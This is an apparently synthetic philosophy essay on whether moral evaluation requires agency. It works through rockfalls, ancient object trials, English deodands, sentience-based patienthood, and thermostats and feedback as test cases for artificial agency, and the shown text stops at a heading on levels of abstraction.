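# Does moral evaluation presuppose agency? From falling rocks to artificial agents

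## Agents, patients and kinds of moral judgement

In moral philosophy, the *agency condition* is the claim that only agents, meaning things that act, are open to moral evaluation for what they do. It explains why nobody blames a rock that kills a hiker. The rock did nothing, so there is no conduct to judge. The claim seems obvious for rocks and healthy adults, but philosophers disagree about dogs, small children, companies and computer programs, partly because they disagree about what counts as acting, and partly because "moral evaluation" covers several different judgements.

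A hiker on a mountain path dies when a rock hits her on the head. Frost could have loosened the rock, a dog chasing a marmot along the ledge above could have knocked it loose, a four-year-old could have thrown it, or an adult could have seen her coming and thrown it. The harm to the hiker and her family is the same in all four cases.

The cases differ in how the rock came to fall. Frost has no aim. The dog had an aim, but it was after the marmot and made the rock fall by accident. The child meant to throw the rock but may have had no idea what a rock does to a skull. The adult knew, and could have treated that knowledge as a reason to leave the rock alone. Aim, intention, understanding and the capacity to respond to a reason therefore first appear in different cases, and it is not obvious which of them a given moral judgement requires.

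Small changes to the adult's case matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a comparable example, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She certainly caused the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame for it.

### Agents and patients

An *agent* is something that acts, as opposed to something to which things merely happen. What this requires is the matter in dispute, so the definition leaves it open. A *moral agent* is an agent whose conduct can be right or wrong. A *moral patient* is something that others can wrong, or whose good counts for its own sake. ("Patient" has its old sense here, of one who undergoes something.)

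The most important words in that last definition are "for its own sake". Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, objected to cruelty to animals because he thought it would make people crueller to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, such a reason gives the animal no moral standing, because it concerns the sake of other people. Similarly, a vandal who slashes a painting may wrong its owner, but hardly the painting. A Cambridge University Press chapter on *moral status* explains that paintings and cars have no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for them.

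The definitions of moral agent and moral patient must be kept separate because a being can be a patient without being an agent. A nurse who leaves a newborn unfed wrongs the newborn, but a newborn who scratches the nurse's eye does nothing wrong. We can start an ethical evaluation from the agent and ask what it did and whether it should have, or start from the patient and ask what others owe it. Only the second approach applies to the newborn.

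Most people are more confident about the moral status of infants than the theories justify. On the commonsense view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status describes it, infants have the highest moral status, with the same strong protection against killing that adults have. The entry surveys attempts to explain how infants can have that status while most animals lack it, and concludes that none fully succeeds.

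Some writers use "moral patient" more narrowly. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan keeps the term for beings that are patients but not agents. His reason, in a passage that appears in *Introduction to Part One*, is that such beings cannot apply moral principles when deciding what to do. They "cannot do what is right, nor can they do what is wrong", even though their actions may harm others. In the wider sense, a healthy adult such as the hiker is both a patient and an agent.

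How do the two classes fit together? Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has listed the five logical possibilities:

- The classes coincide: every moral agent is a moral patient, and every patient is an agent.
- Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents.
- Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients.
- The classes overlap, and each has members that the other lacks.
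- The classes have no members in common.

Most moral theories hold either that moral agents and moral patients are the same class or that agents are only some of the patients. Floridi calls the first view the "standard" position and attributes it to Kant and many Christian ethicists. The second view allows animals to be patients without being agents, and it has gained ground with the growth of environmental ethics since the 1960s. Regan, for example, moved from the first view to the second. In a preface on the National Humanities Center's page *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), he places himself in the Kantian tradition but disagrees with Kant about who deserves respect. For Kant, only those who can apply impartial moral principles to their decisions have a right to respect. Regan extends this right to animals that have what he calls a life of their own to live, whether or not they can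 reason about morality.

Floridi dismisses the other three possibilities. A complete separation of agents and patients is unrealistic, since ordinary adults belong to both classes. The remaining two require an agent that is not a patient, and his only candidate is something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but which nothing can affect.

That dismissal seems too quick, because it treats anything that can be affected as a patient. Sunlight affects a painting, but that doesn't make the painting a moral patient. If moral patients need interests, as the Cambridge chapter says, then a machine that acted but had no interests would be an agent without being a patient, and there would be nothing supernatural about it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that all agents are normally understood to be patients too. But that assumption comes from a time when people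 were the only agents anyone had to think about, and it needs an argument once there are other candidates.

### Four kinds of moral judgement

People pass several different judgements on the hiker's death, and the agency condition may hold for some of them and fail for others.

The simplest kind of moral judgement is that a state of affairs is bad. Her death is bad however the rock came to fall. Malle (2020) points out in *Moral Judgments*, a review of research on moral psychology, that people can make this kind of judgement about nearly anything, including sounds, objects, accidents, persons and groups. No agent has to be involved. A death in an earthquake is bad, perhaps as bad as a death at someone's hands.

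A different judgement is that an act is wrong, as it was when the adult threw the rock at the hiker. In ordinary speech, people apply this judgement to a much narrower range of things, mostly intentional acts. Malle took a random sample of 100 uses of the phrase "morally wrong" from a billion-word collection of American English and found only one that arguably concerned unintentional behaviour. The phrase "How wrong was what happened" does not occur in the collection. Whether an act is wrong also depends on the reason for it. It is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not when he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

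People also judge a person's character to be vicious. A man who enjoys dropping rocks near strangers to see them jump is cruel even if he never hits anyone. Judgements of character can differ from judgements of acts. In an experiment by Uhlmann and Zhu that Malle reports, participants thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, but they took the sex as the stronger sign of a bad or abnormal character. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that the philosopher Gary Watson called this side of moral assessment the "aretaic" face of responsibility, from the Greek word for excellence, and tied it to what conduct reveals about the self behind it.

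Finally, we can judge an agent blameworthy. The adult who threw the rock deserves blame for the death. To have *moral responsibility* is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for one's conduct. The word "responsible" has other uses that are easily confused with this one. Frost was responsible for the rockfall in the sense of causing it, and a park warden may be responsible for the path in the sense that its upkeep is her duty. Neither use implies that anyone deserves blame.

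"Blame" is just as ambiguous. People blame the weather for a closed road. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, accept this use but distinguish it from the blame that matters in ethics, which is fitting only towards responsible agents whom others may hold to account. Accountability raises a concern about fairness. In their example, it might be unfair to blame a small child for failing to break up a fight between her siblings.

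People can escape blame by having an excuse or an exemption. The adult who had every reason to think the slope below was empty has an *excuse*, because she is the sort of being whom others can blame but they should not blame her in this instance. The four-year-old has an *exemption*, because nobody can reasonably demand as much of him as of an adult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility, Watson also introduced these two terms, for a contrast in the work of P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that blame is closely connected to emotions such as resentment and to the good or ill will that people show one another. It would be odd to say that the rock has an excuse or an exemption, since an excuse presupposes someone who might have been guilty, and even an exemption applies most naturally to beings who resemble the guilty in some way.

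The boundary between wrongness and blame is the hardest to draw. According to Holmes's review of *Ways to be Blameworthy*, the moral philosopher Elinor Mason takes it to be obvious that someone can act wrongly without being blameworthy, and equally obvious that the two are connected somehow. The psychological evidence is compatible with a difference. In the studies that Malle reviews, people's blame varied more with the outcome of an act than their judgements of wrongness did, and people also blame someone for an accident that the person could and should have prevented. A few studies found nearly identical ratings for "wrong" and "blameworthy", but Malle suspects that their design produced this result, because they asked about acts already over and used rating scales throughout. Surveys of how people use these words cannot settle whether that use is right.

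This boundary matters a great deal for the agency condition. Samuel Mason argues in a doctoral thesis that wrongness derives from blame. Mason (2023) defines an act as wrong, roughly, if it breaks standards such that the agent would be blameworthy for breaking them without an excuse. An adult with an excuse still does wrong on this account, since she would be blameworthy without it. But it seems that a being nobody could ever fittingly blame could not do wrong, unless its incapacity counts as just another excuse. If it does not, wrongness would require whatever blame requires of its target.

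By contrast, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define a moral agent as anything that can perform actions for good or evil, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. To count as an agent at all, it must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. On their view, a dog or a piece of software could be the source of a moral evil without anyone having to blame it. Regan's claim that moral patients can do no wrong is therefore a substantive position in this dispute, not just a definition.

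Three questions therefore need separate answers for any candidate: whether it acts, whether its conduct is open to moral judgement (and to which kind), and whether others can wrong it. Others can wrong a newborn, but its conduct is not open to moral judgement. The reverse might be true of a machine without interests, if there is such a thing.

### Programmed reaction and degrees of agency

A sceptic may think that the rock and the adult differ less than this suggests. The rock fell because of frost and gravity. The adult's arm moved because a brain shaped by inheritance and upbringing reacted to what the adult saw, nerves fired, and muscles contracted. Perhaps all agency is programmed reaction, and the adult just has a longer program. People who raise this worry can mean quite different things by it.

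They may mean that someone could read the program. A mechanic can open a vending machine and trace every step from the coin to the can, which seems to leave nothing for the machine itself to have done. On this view, if a scientist could trace a person's behaviour in the same way, the person would have no agency either.

Or they may mean that the behaviour is rigid, so that the same cue brings the same response whatever is at stake. An automatic door opens for a customer and for a thief. Philosophers raise a version of this worry about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person under hypnosis is unlikely to be responsible, because his behaviour "would be the same, no matter what reasons there were".

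The remaining form of the worry is about where the goals came from. A guided missile adjusts its course very flexibly, but people picked its target. Indoctrination is the human parallel. A brainwashed person may do exactly as she chooses, yet one may doubt that she is responsible for what she does, because other people gave her those desires.

One of these complaints can apply without another. A knee-jerk is rigid, though nobody gave the knee a goal. Systems that learn from data are often opaque even to their makers, who, as Müller notes, do not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. Yet the makers decided what the system should be good at. All three complaints also differ from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, it applies to the adult as much as to the frost.

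Another proposal is that agency comes in degrees and emerges in complex systems whose parts have little or none of it. This would soften the contrast between the falling rock and the adult on the ledge, since there need not be a sharp line between them, only systems with more or less of whatever agency consists in. At the bottom of the scale would be *minimal agency*, the least a system must have to count as acting at all. Calling a system a minimal agent does not imply that anyone can judge it morally.

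James Moor's classification of machines, which Müller summarises, has a somewhat similar structure, although Moor sorts machines into types and does not measure amounts. The first type is machines whose work merely has an ethical impact, such as robot jockeys. The second is machines with safe conduct built in, such as an autopilot, and the third is machines that work out explicitly what would be best. The fourth is full ethical agents, which can make moral judgements and give reasonable grounds for them, as an average adult can.

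Even if agency comes in degrees, it does not follow that blame does too. Müller distinguishes the engineer's notion of autonomy, which is how far a system runs without human control, from the stronger notion on which philosophers base responsibility. Engineers can make a robot more autonomous in their sense without raising the question of whether it is responsible, so anyone who thinks agency comes in degrees still has to say at what degree, if any, blame begins.

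## Why a falling rock does no wrong

In ancient Athens, the hiker's family could have taken the rock to court. Beside the Prytaneum, the town hall, the Athenians held murder trials for unidentified killers, animals, and inanimate things such as stones, beams and pieces of iron that had fallen on someone. According to *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, these trials followed due process, and the Athenians threw a guilty object out of their territory.

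So people have not always thought it absurd to try a stone for murder. This seems to count against the agency condition, unless the trials had some purpose other than blame.

### Trials of objects

The Athenians believed that a killing, even an unintended one, polluted the whole community and could bring plague and drought until somebody removed the pollution. Judges in murder trials sat in the open air to avoid sharing a roof with the polluted defendant. Given this belief, throwing a stone over the border makes sense even if nobody blames the stone, just as people might burn a plague victim's bedding without blaming it.

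Plato, in the *Laws* (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1926), wrote the practice into the legal code of an imaginary city. When a lifeless thing kills someone, a relative must appoint the nearest neighbour to judge it, "thus making atonement on behalf of himself and all his kindred", and the thing, if convicted, is cast over the border. Plato exempts lightning and other bolts from heaven. His rule covers both things that fall on a person and things that a person falls against. A boulder that someone trips over has not done anything, so convicting it can hardly be a judgment of its conduct. Plato classifies murders and woundings by people as involuntary, angry, fearful or deliberate, but the judge of a boulder does not have to make these distinctions.

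Some Greek cases sound more like blame. In a set of model speeches by the Athenian orator Antiphon, a javelin kills a boy watching a youth practise in the gymnasium, and the question is whether the boy, the youth or the javelin was at fault. The statesman Pericles and the sophist Protagoras reportedly spent a whole day arguing about a similar case. On the island of Thasos, a man whipped the bronze statue of Theagenes, a dead athlete who had been his enemy, every night until it fell on him and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians threw it into the sea.

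The Thasians may have thought that the statue had hit back. *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things* traces the trials to animism, the belief that things such as rivers and trees are alive, although by historical times the trials had become ceremonies. The travel writer Pausanias reports in his *Description of Greece* that the Athenians of his day still tried an axe every year for killing an ox. The original axe had been acquitted. If the trials did begin in animism, the earliest judges may really have blamed the stone. But they would have done so because they mistakenly believed it could act, as we would expect if the agency condition is true.

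English law had a similar institution until 1846. A *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God", was an animal or object that had caused a person's death, and its owner had to forfeit it or pay its value. *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) lists horses, pigs, carts, wells and a pot of scalding water. In theory the king's almoner spent the proceeds on charity "for the appeasing of God's wrath", in the words of a legal encyclopedia reproduced in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*.

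At least one English jury blamed rocks for a death. In 1386 Maynard Fanyeheline, a ten-year-old German boy with epilepsy, had a seizure aboard a ship in the port of Boston, Lincolnshire. He fell, hit his head on the rocks beside the ship, and died two days later. The jury could have declared the ship a deodand, but it blamed the rocks instead and valued them at fourpence. Medieval lawyers clearly stated only one requirement for a deodand, that the object had to be moving, and the rocks presumably were not.

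Butler explains the verdict as compassion for the ship's owner, and other juries were just as inventive. After a man died in a fulling mill in 1377, the jury condemned only the part that moved, valued at three shillings, so the miller kept his mill. After a manure heap on a London wharf collapsed under a shipman and threw him into the Thames, the jury blamed only the bottom of the heap, which was worth nothing.

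Juries could also be harsh, but towards people rather than things. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, finds that they seem to have weighed negligence and retribution as well as movement. On Christmas Eve 1841, a train on the Great Western Railway hit a landslide at Sonning and nine people died. The company had put the third-class coaches near the engine, where the heavy goods behind crushed them. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and made it pay by imposing a deodand of £1,000 on the train.

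Sometimes the money went to the bereaved. In London in 1825, two widows received deodands of £50 on a coach and horses and £10 on a cask of ginger. But the bereaved had no right to the money, and Kirton-Darling stresses how much depended on the discretion of juries and of whoever owned the claim to the deodand. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave relatives the right to sue for damages after a death, so a widow could seek compensation from a negligent railway company without anyone having to blame the train.

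### The argument from guidance

The history removes an apparent counterexample to the agency condition, but it doesn't give us a reason to accept it. The most natural argument for it starts from what moral standards are for:

1. A moral standard can make a thing's behaviour right or wrong only if the standard could guide that behaviour.
2. A standard can guide the behaviour only of an agent.
3. So only an agent's behaviour can be right or wrong.
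4. A rock is not an agent.
5. So the rock's fall onto the hiker was neither right nor wrong.

A standard guides a thing's behaviour when the thing behaves as it does partly because it grasps the standard or the considerations behind it. Conforming to the standard is not enough. A rock lying still on a ledge conforms to a rule against killing hikers, but it would lie there just the same if the rule required killing them.

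The first premise is only about right and wrong. We judge many things by standards that could never guide them. A knife is good if it is sharp, and a climber may call a rock face sound or rotten. But "don't throw rocks at people" is an instruction, and when frost loosens a rock, there is no one who could follow it.

The second premise depends on what distinguishes an action from other behaviour. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives a standard account. If John drinks the milk, we explain it by his fear that he is dehydrated and his belief that milk will help. If he falls over because someone shoved him, we explain it by the shove rather than his beliefs. A standard can affect whether John drinks, because it can affect what he believes and wants, but it can't affect his fall once he has been pushed.

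It follows that people can also behave as rocks do. If the adult on the ledge had slipped and landed on the hiker, her fall would have been no more wrong than the rock's, although going out on a wet ledge above a path might have been wrong. The argument therefore excludes a kind of behaviour from moral evaluation, and a rock does no wrong because all its behaviour is of that kind.

The first premise also excludes more than the agency condition does. If a dog acts but cannot grasp any moral standard, the premise implies that its conduct is neither right nor wrong, even though the dog is an agent. Floridi and Sanders would reject the premise, since their 2004 paper on artificial agents allows something without mental states to be a moral agent. They would still exclude the rock because it is not adaptable, so the first premise needs more scrutiny in harder cases.

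Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes the same point in *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*. A reader had suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree about whether the fox should eat the rabbit. Yudkowsky replies that, by that reasoning, hot air disagrees with us when it rises where we would fall. He argues that we should infer a moral disagreement from a difference in behaviour only if the behaviour comes from something inside the system, which few systems have, that represents moral arguments of the sort that might give us a reason to change our minds.

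This helps explain why we can't even say that the rock made a moral mistake. The rock has no view about what to do, so it has nothing to be mistaken about, whereas a person who does wrong out of bad principles has a view that we can try to argue her out of.

Yudkowsky goes further, saying that the rabbit is "just eating grass, like a rock rolls downhill". Several commenters objected. One pointed out that a rabbit's nervous system lets it choose, within limits, when and where to eat. Another argued that animals, unlike rocks, search for plans and learn to select different ones. I think they are right that the comparison is too crude. A rabbit that stays in its burrow because it smells a fox is doing something that no rock does. Yudkowsky's point about disagreement shows that a rabbit holds no moral position, but it doesn't settle whether the rabbit acts.

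### Four objections

Some people would call the hiker's death an evil even if an earthquake had killed her. Philosophers traditionally distinguish *moral evil*, such as war and torture, from *natural evil*, such as floods and disease. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders describe moral evil as the product of human agency and natural evil as the product of nonhuman agency. They define an action as evil if it does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to whatever it acts on. Under this definition, an earthquake or a rock can perform an evil action.

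But the definition defines evil entirely by the harm to the patient. By that definition, the rockfall is evil only in the sense that something bad happened to the hiker, which nobody denies and which needs no agent. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that moral evil implies autonomy and responsibility, and they do not attribute those to earthquakes.

Their discussion of how natural evils change supports the agency condition. They define natural evil as whatever evil people do not initiate and cannot prevent, defuse or control, so the category shrinks as technology improves. A plague that nobody could have stopped was a natural evil. If a government could stop the same plague and doesn't, people are responsible for the deaths. Similarly, once engineers can hang steel netting on a slope, a rockfall may be the fault of a park warden who had the netting but didn't put it up. The rock is the same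 in either case, so the moral difference comes from what an agent could have done about it.

A more technical objection is that we could say the rock ought not to have fallen in the same way that people say life ought not to be so unfair, without accusing anybody. John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), calls an ought like this "unowned", because it belongs to nobody. Mark Schroeder, in *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (2011), gives the example of Larry, who has suffered so much undeserved bad luck that he ought to win the lottery, though saying so isn't advice to Larry.

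We can say that the rock ought not to have fallen, and this is probably true. It means that things would have been better, or fairer, if the rock had stayed put. Schroeder distinguishes this evaluative "ought" from a deliberative one, which connects an agent to an action and is the one we use when we decide what to do or advise someone else. In his example, Larry ought to win the lottery in the evaluative sense, but if he doesn't win, he hasn't failed to do anything he should have done. Likewise, the rock broke no obligation by falling.

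The argument does not depend on Schroeder's theory that "ought" has two senses. Many logicians and linguists instead treat every ought as a claim about a whole state of affairs, so that "the nurse ought to feed the newborn" means that it ought to be the case that the nurse feeds the newborn. If they are right, the sentence about the rock has the same form as the sentence about the nurse. But the state of affairs includes both the nurse and the newborn, and if the feeding doesn't happen, only the nurse has done wrong. Anyone who uses a single "ought" still has to explain this difference, and the obvious explanation is that the ought could have guided the nurse but not the newborn.

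The third objection is that a rock does do things in one ordinary sense, contrary to the familiar explanation that it does nothing. Acid dissolves metal, rivers carve valleys, and the rock broke the hiker's skull. In *Agents and their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman hold that to act is to cause something to happen, and that both people and inanimate things can do this.

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) accept that, in a sense, a river acts on its banks, but they define an agent more narrowly, as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Any sorting of the data a system receives counts as a model. An electron has both a position and a spin, so in principle it could sort its interactions by these two features and count as an agent. "Two electrons likewise count as an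 agent", they add, while admitting that this is counterintuitive.

This definition may not exclude rocks. A crack in a rock is a trace of past frosts, and it affects what the next frost will do. Barzegar and colleagues would presumably deny that a crack is a model, since they say that having parts and storing information are not enough for agency. But if an electron can sort data by having a position and a spin, it's hard to see why a rock can't do it by having cracks. They also make no claim about ethics. They want a notion of agency that might help interpret quantum mechanics, where it matters what counts as an observer.

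If we adopt one of these wide senses, the rock may be an agent, so the fourth premise may well be false. The second premise would still be true but would no longer help to exclude the rock. The conclusion still holds. No moral standard could guide an acid or a pair of electrons, so the first premise rules them out directly, whatever we call them. The wide senses do show that the explanation "it does nothing" was carelessly worded, since the rock did something to the hiker, though nothing that a moral standard could have guided.

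The remaining objection is that artefacts often seem to play a moral role. The French sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that a police officer and a speed bump can enforce the same rule against speeding. On Brey's reading, he concluded that things can be moral agents too, and that people never act alone. For example, I wear a seat belt partly because I decide to, and partly because of the warning light in the car, the engineers who put it there and the police who check.

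Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, whose view Brey also discusses, are more selective. They count a speed bump as an agent because its designers meant it to slow cars down. A pothole also slows cars down, but nobody meant it to, so it is not an agent. On their view, the rock that killed the hiker would not be an agent either. But if the warden rolled a physically identical rock across a track to keep cars out, that rock would apparently be an agent. This seems like a good reason to attribute the agency to the warden instead. Brey agrees, and uses a term from the philosopher John Searle to say that the speed bump has only *derived intentionality*, a purpose that comes from the people who installed it. It would be false to say that the speed bump intended the car to slow down.

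Brey instead uses the term *moral factor* for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is a positive, intentional factor in safe driving. Oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is a negative, intentional one, and the falling rock is a negative, accidental one. With this term, we can say that a badly designed road matters morally without claiming that the road did wrong.

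He gives several reasons for not stretching "moral agent" to cover artefacts. One is that calling a screwdriver an agent damages our image of human beings as special. This might make us wish that screwdrivers were not agents, but it is no evidence that they aren't. A better reason is that we deal with people and artefacts differently. We can rebuild or remove a speed bump, but we can't argue with it as we can with a driver. Latour may be right that the driver depends on a network of people and things, just as the adult on the ledge needed a rock in order to kill. But only the adult could have treated the hiker's life as a reason to stop.

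### Why nobody can wrong a rock

Smashing a rock, like slashing a painting, may wrong the owner but surely not the thing itself. One possible explanation, as before, is that a rock is not an agent. The more common explanation is that a rock is not *sentient*, meaning that it cannot feel anything, such as pleasure or pain. A rock lacks both agency and sentience, so to tell which explanation is right, we need to look at beings that have one without the other.

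Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that have sensations and emotions and take a deep interest in the weather. They hope for sunshine, but they can't do anything about it and have no disposition even to try. Thinking may be a kind of doing, so we can also take away their thoughts and leave only the warmth of the sun and the misery of the cold. Holding a blowtorch to such a creature for fun would still be doing something terrible to it. If so, the rock's lack of agency does not explain why nobody can wrong it.

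Suppose a robot has no conscious experience but explores a cave to collect samples, changing its plans when a passage floods and working its way around every obstacle. If a rival team smashes it, I am inclined to say they have wronged only its owners, because the robot has lost nothing that it could miss. But this case is less clear than the first. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), is inclined to think that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could count morally even without feelings, because it would have aims that others could frustrate.

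Feeling appears to be enough for moral patienthood, while it's controversial whether acting without feeling could be. The rock's lack of sentience is therefore a better explanation of why it isn't a moral patient than its lack of agency, though if Kagan is right, we should add that the rock has no aims either. This explanation assumes that rocks feel nothing. Panpsychists think that the basic constituents of matter have some simple form of experience, but most of them deny that a rock has experiences of its own, just as a crowd of people with headaches does not itself have a headache.

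Some environmental ethicists reject sentience as the test of whether something matters morally. Kenneth Goodpaster, in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), argues that the test should be whether it is alive. Plants have needs, such as water and light, which we can meet or thwart. Sentience evolved because it helps animals stay alive. Pain, for example, warns them of damage. Goodpaster thinks it would be odd if the warning mattered morally and the life it protects did not.

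This last step is not very convincing. The reason a capacity evolved does not determine what is valuable about it. People may have evolved to enjoy sweet things because sugar kept their ancestors alive, but a diabetic's pleasure in a peach still has value. Goodpaster's point about needs is stronger. It makes sense to say that a drought is bad for an oak, and this doesn't just mean that somebody will miss the oak.

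Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), builds a theory on this point. He describes each organism as a "teleological center of life" because its growth and inner workings all tend towards keeping it alive and letting it reproduce. (Whether such self-maintenance gives an organism goals is a separate question, which comes up with bacteria.) An organism therefore has a good of its own, whether or not it is aware of it. To argue that we owe it respect, Taylor also relies on a wider outlook in which human beings are members of the community of life on the same terms as other species, and are not inherently superior to them. A reader who rejects this outlook can agree that a drought is bad for an oak and still deny that anyone wrongs the oak by not watering it.

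Even if Goodpaster and Taylor are right, their arguments do not apply to rocks. A rock has no needs, and nothing in it works to keep it whole. Frost that splits a rock does not injure it or set it back, because the split does not prevent anything the rock was doing or needed. On Taylor's theory, scrubbing a boulder with wire wool might be wrong, but the wrong would be to the lichens growing on it. Aldo Leopold's land ethic comes a little closer to covering rocks, since he included soils and waters in the community that he wanted people to respect. But it is hard to get from respect for a community to the claim that breaking any stone in it wrongs that stone.

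Floridi and Sanders's information ethics does seem to cover rocks, since it starts from the "data entity" instead of from life. They avoid the word "harm" because it suggests a creature with a nervous system, and prefer "damage", with annihilation as the most severe kind. An entity's welfare then depends on the information that makes it what it is and on the operations it can perform. This might work for a computer program, whose specification defines what counts as a working copy and what counts as a corrupted one. A rock has no specification, so when frost splits it, we could say that one rock has perished or that two have come into existence. Nothing about the rock itself is a reason to regret the loss more than we welcome the gain.

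## Whether a thermostat or a learning machine acts

A thermostat, unlike a rock, responds to the results of its own behaviour. Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C switches the heater on when the room cools to 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. When it is 5°C outside, the room loses about 1.5°C an hour, and the heater adds 4.5°C an hour while it runs. The heater therefore runs for about 40 minutes, then stays off for about 80 minutes while the room cools. If the temperature outside drops to −10°C, the room loses heat twice as fast, so the heater runs for 80 minutes and stays off for 40. The room still stays between 19°C and 21°C without anyone touching the dial.

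A timer that ran the heater for 40 minutes in every two hours would work just as well on the milder day. On the colder day the room would cool to about 5°C, because the room's temperature doesn't affect the timer. The thermostat works on both days because of *negative feedback*. The heater changes the temperature, the temperature affects the thermostat, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off to bring the room back toward the set temperature.

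### Feedback and purpose

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that machines with feedback behave purposefully, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as directed at a goal. Their example was a torpedo that homes in on its target. A clock, by contrast, serves its owner's purposes, but its behaviour isn't directed at any final state.

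Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to require a future event, such as a torpedo hitting a ship, to cause what happens now. Feedback requires only present causes. The current gap between the torpedo's course and the ship steers the torpedo, just as the current gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting switches the heater on or off.

Their definition ties a goal to an actual object or event, but sometimes no such object or event exists. Israel Scheffler pointed out in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) that a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. Similarly, a thermostat keeps signalling for heat after the heater has broken, though the room gets no nearer to 20°C. If the thermostat still has a purpose then, the purpose must depend on something inside it rather than on the outcome of its behaviour.

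In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about other matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand thermostats, but he thought they were legitimate and that such a simple case helps clarify what we are doing when we ascribe beliefs to more complicated machines.

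John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a theory of mind should explain the difference between people, who have beliefs, and thermostats, which don't. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, he argued, and none of these descriptions could apply to a piece of metal on the wall. This is a good objection to saying that thermostats believe things as we do, but McCarthy ascribed to them only as much belief as their few states could support. He needed a reason to ascribe beliefs to thermostats but not to rocks.

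### The intentional stance

To take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes this stance as the highest of Dennett's three levels. We examine a system's physical properties at the lowest level and how its design makes it work at the middle one. A person playing against a chess program can't trace its circuits during a game, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

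We gain no predictions by taking the same stance towards a rock and saying that it wants to reach the bottom of the hill. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives this reason for not taking the stance towards a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we made up a desire to match. To predict where a rolling rock will go, we need to know the slope and the obstacles, and once we know them, adding a desire doesn't improve the prediction.

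Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat is slightly more useful. Someone who knows only that it "wants" the room to be at 20°C can predict that opening a window will turn the heater on, whether the device contains a microchip or a strip of metal that bends as it cools. But very little ties its states to temperature in particular. Dennett noted that if we connected the same device to a water tank, its "beliefs" would be about the water level. He imagined giving a thermostat more senses and more ways to warm the house, so that fewer such reinterpretations would fit. He thought there was no point at which a mere regulator would suddenly become a real believer.

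However, whether it is useful to attribute desires to a thermostat depends on the person. A heating engineer can predict the thermostat's behavior from its design and gains nothing by giving it desires. If the thermostat acts only because the rest of us find it convenient to talk that way, its agency seems to be more a fact about us than about the thermostat.

### A heater wired backwards

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose a test for agency that depends less on what anyone finds convenient. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does given what it detects. They present this as the first formal causal definition of agents and derive from it a method for finding agents in experimental data.

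Suppose an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that the "on" signal turns it off and the "off" signal turns it on. If the room is at 18°C, the thermostat signals "on", the heater stays off, and the room cools to the outside temperature of 5°C. If the room is at 22°C, the thermostat signals "off", the heater starts, and the room warms towards 50°C. The thermostat still signals "on" at 19°C and below and "off" at 21°C and above, even though this policy now produces the opposite of the intended result. It fails the test because its policy doesn't change.

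A guest in a strange bathroom does better than the thermostat, because if she turns the tap marked "hot" and gets cold water, she tries the other tap. The thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, but not to whether its response is helping. It works only because its engineer knew that heaters heat. If heaters cooled rooms, the engineer would have designed it the other way round, so the engineer passes the test rather than the thermostat.

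A thermostat that passed the test would be easy to build. It could send each signal for ten minutes, record which one warmed the room, and use that one whenever the room was cold. It would then work whichever way an electrician wired the heater. Yet this thermostat also follows a fixed program, only a few lines long, so freedom from a program can't be what the ordinary thermostat lacks.

The test doesn't specify how soon, or by what process, an agent "would adapt". After a few months of complaints, the manufacturer would replace the faulty thermostats with ones that worked. If the manufacturer counts as part of the system, even the ordinary thermostat belongs to something that adapts. Whoever applies the test therefore has to decide which processes to include.

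### Levels of abstraction

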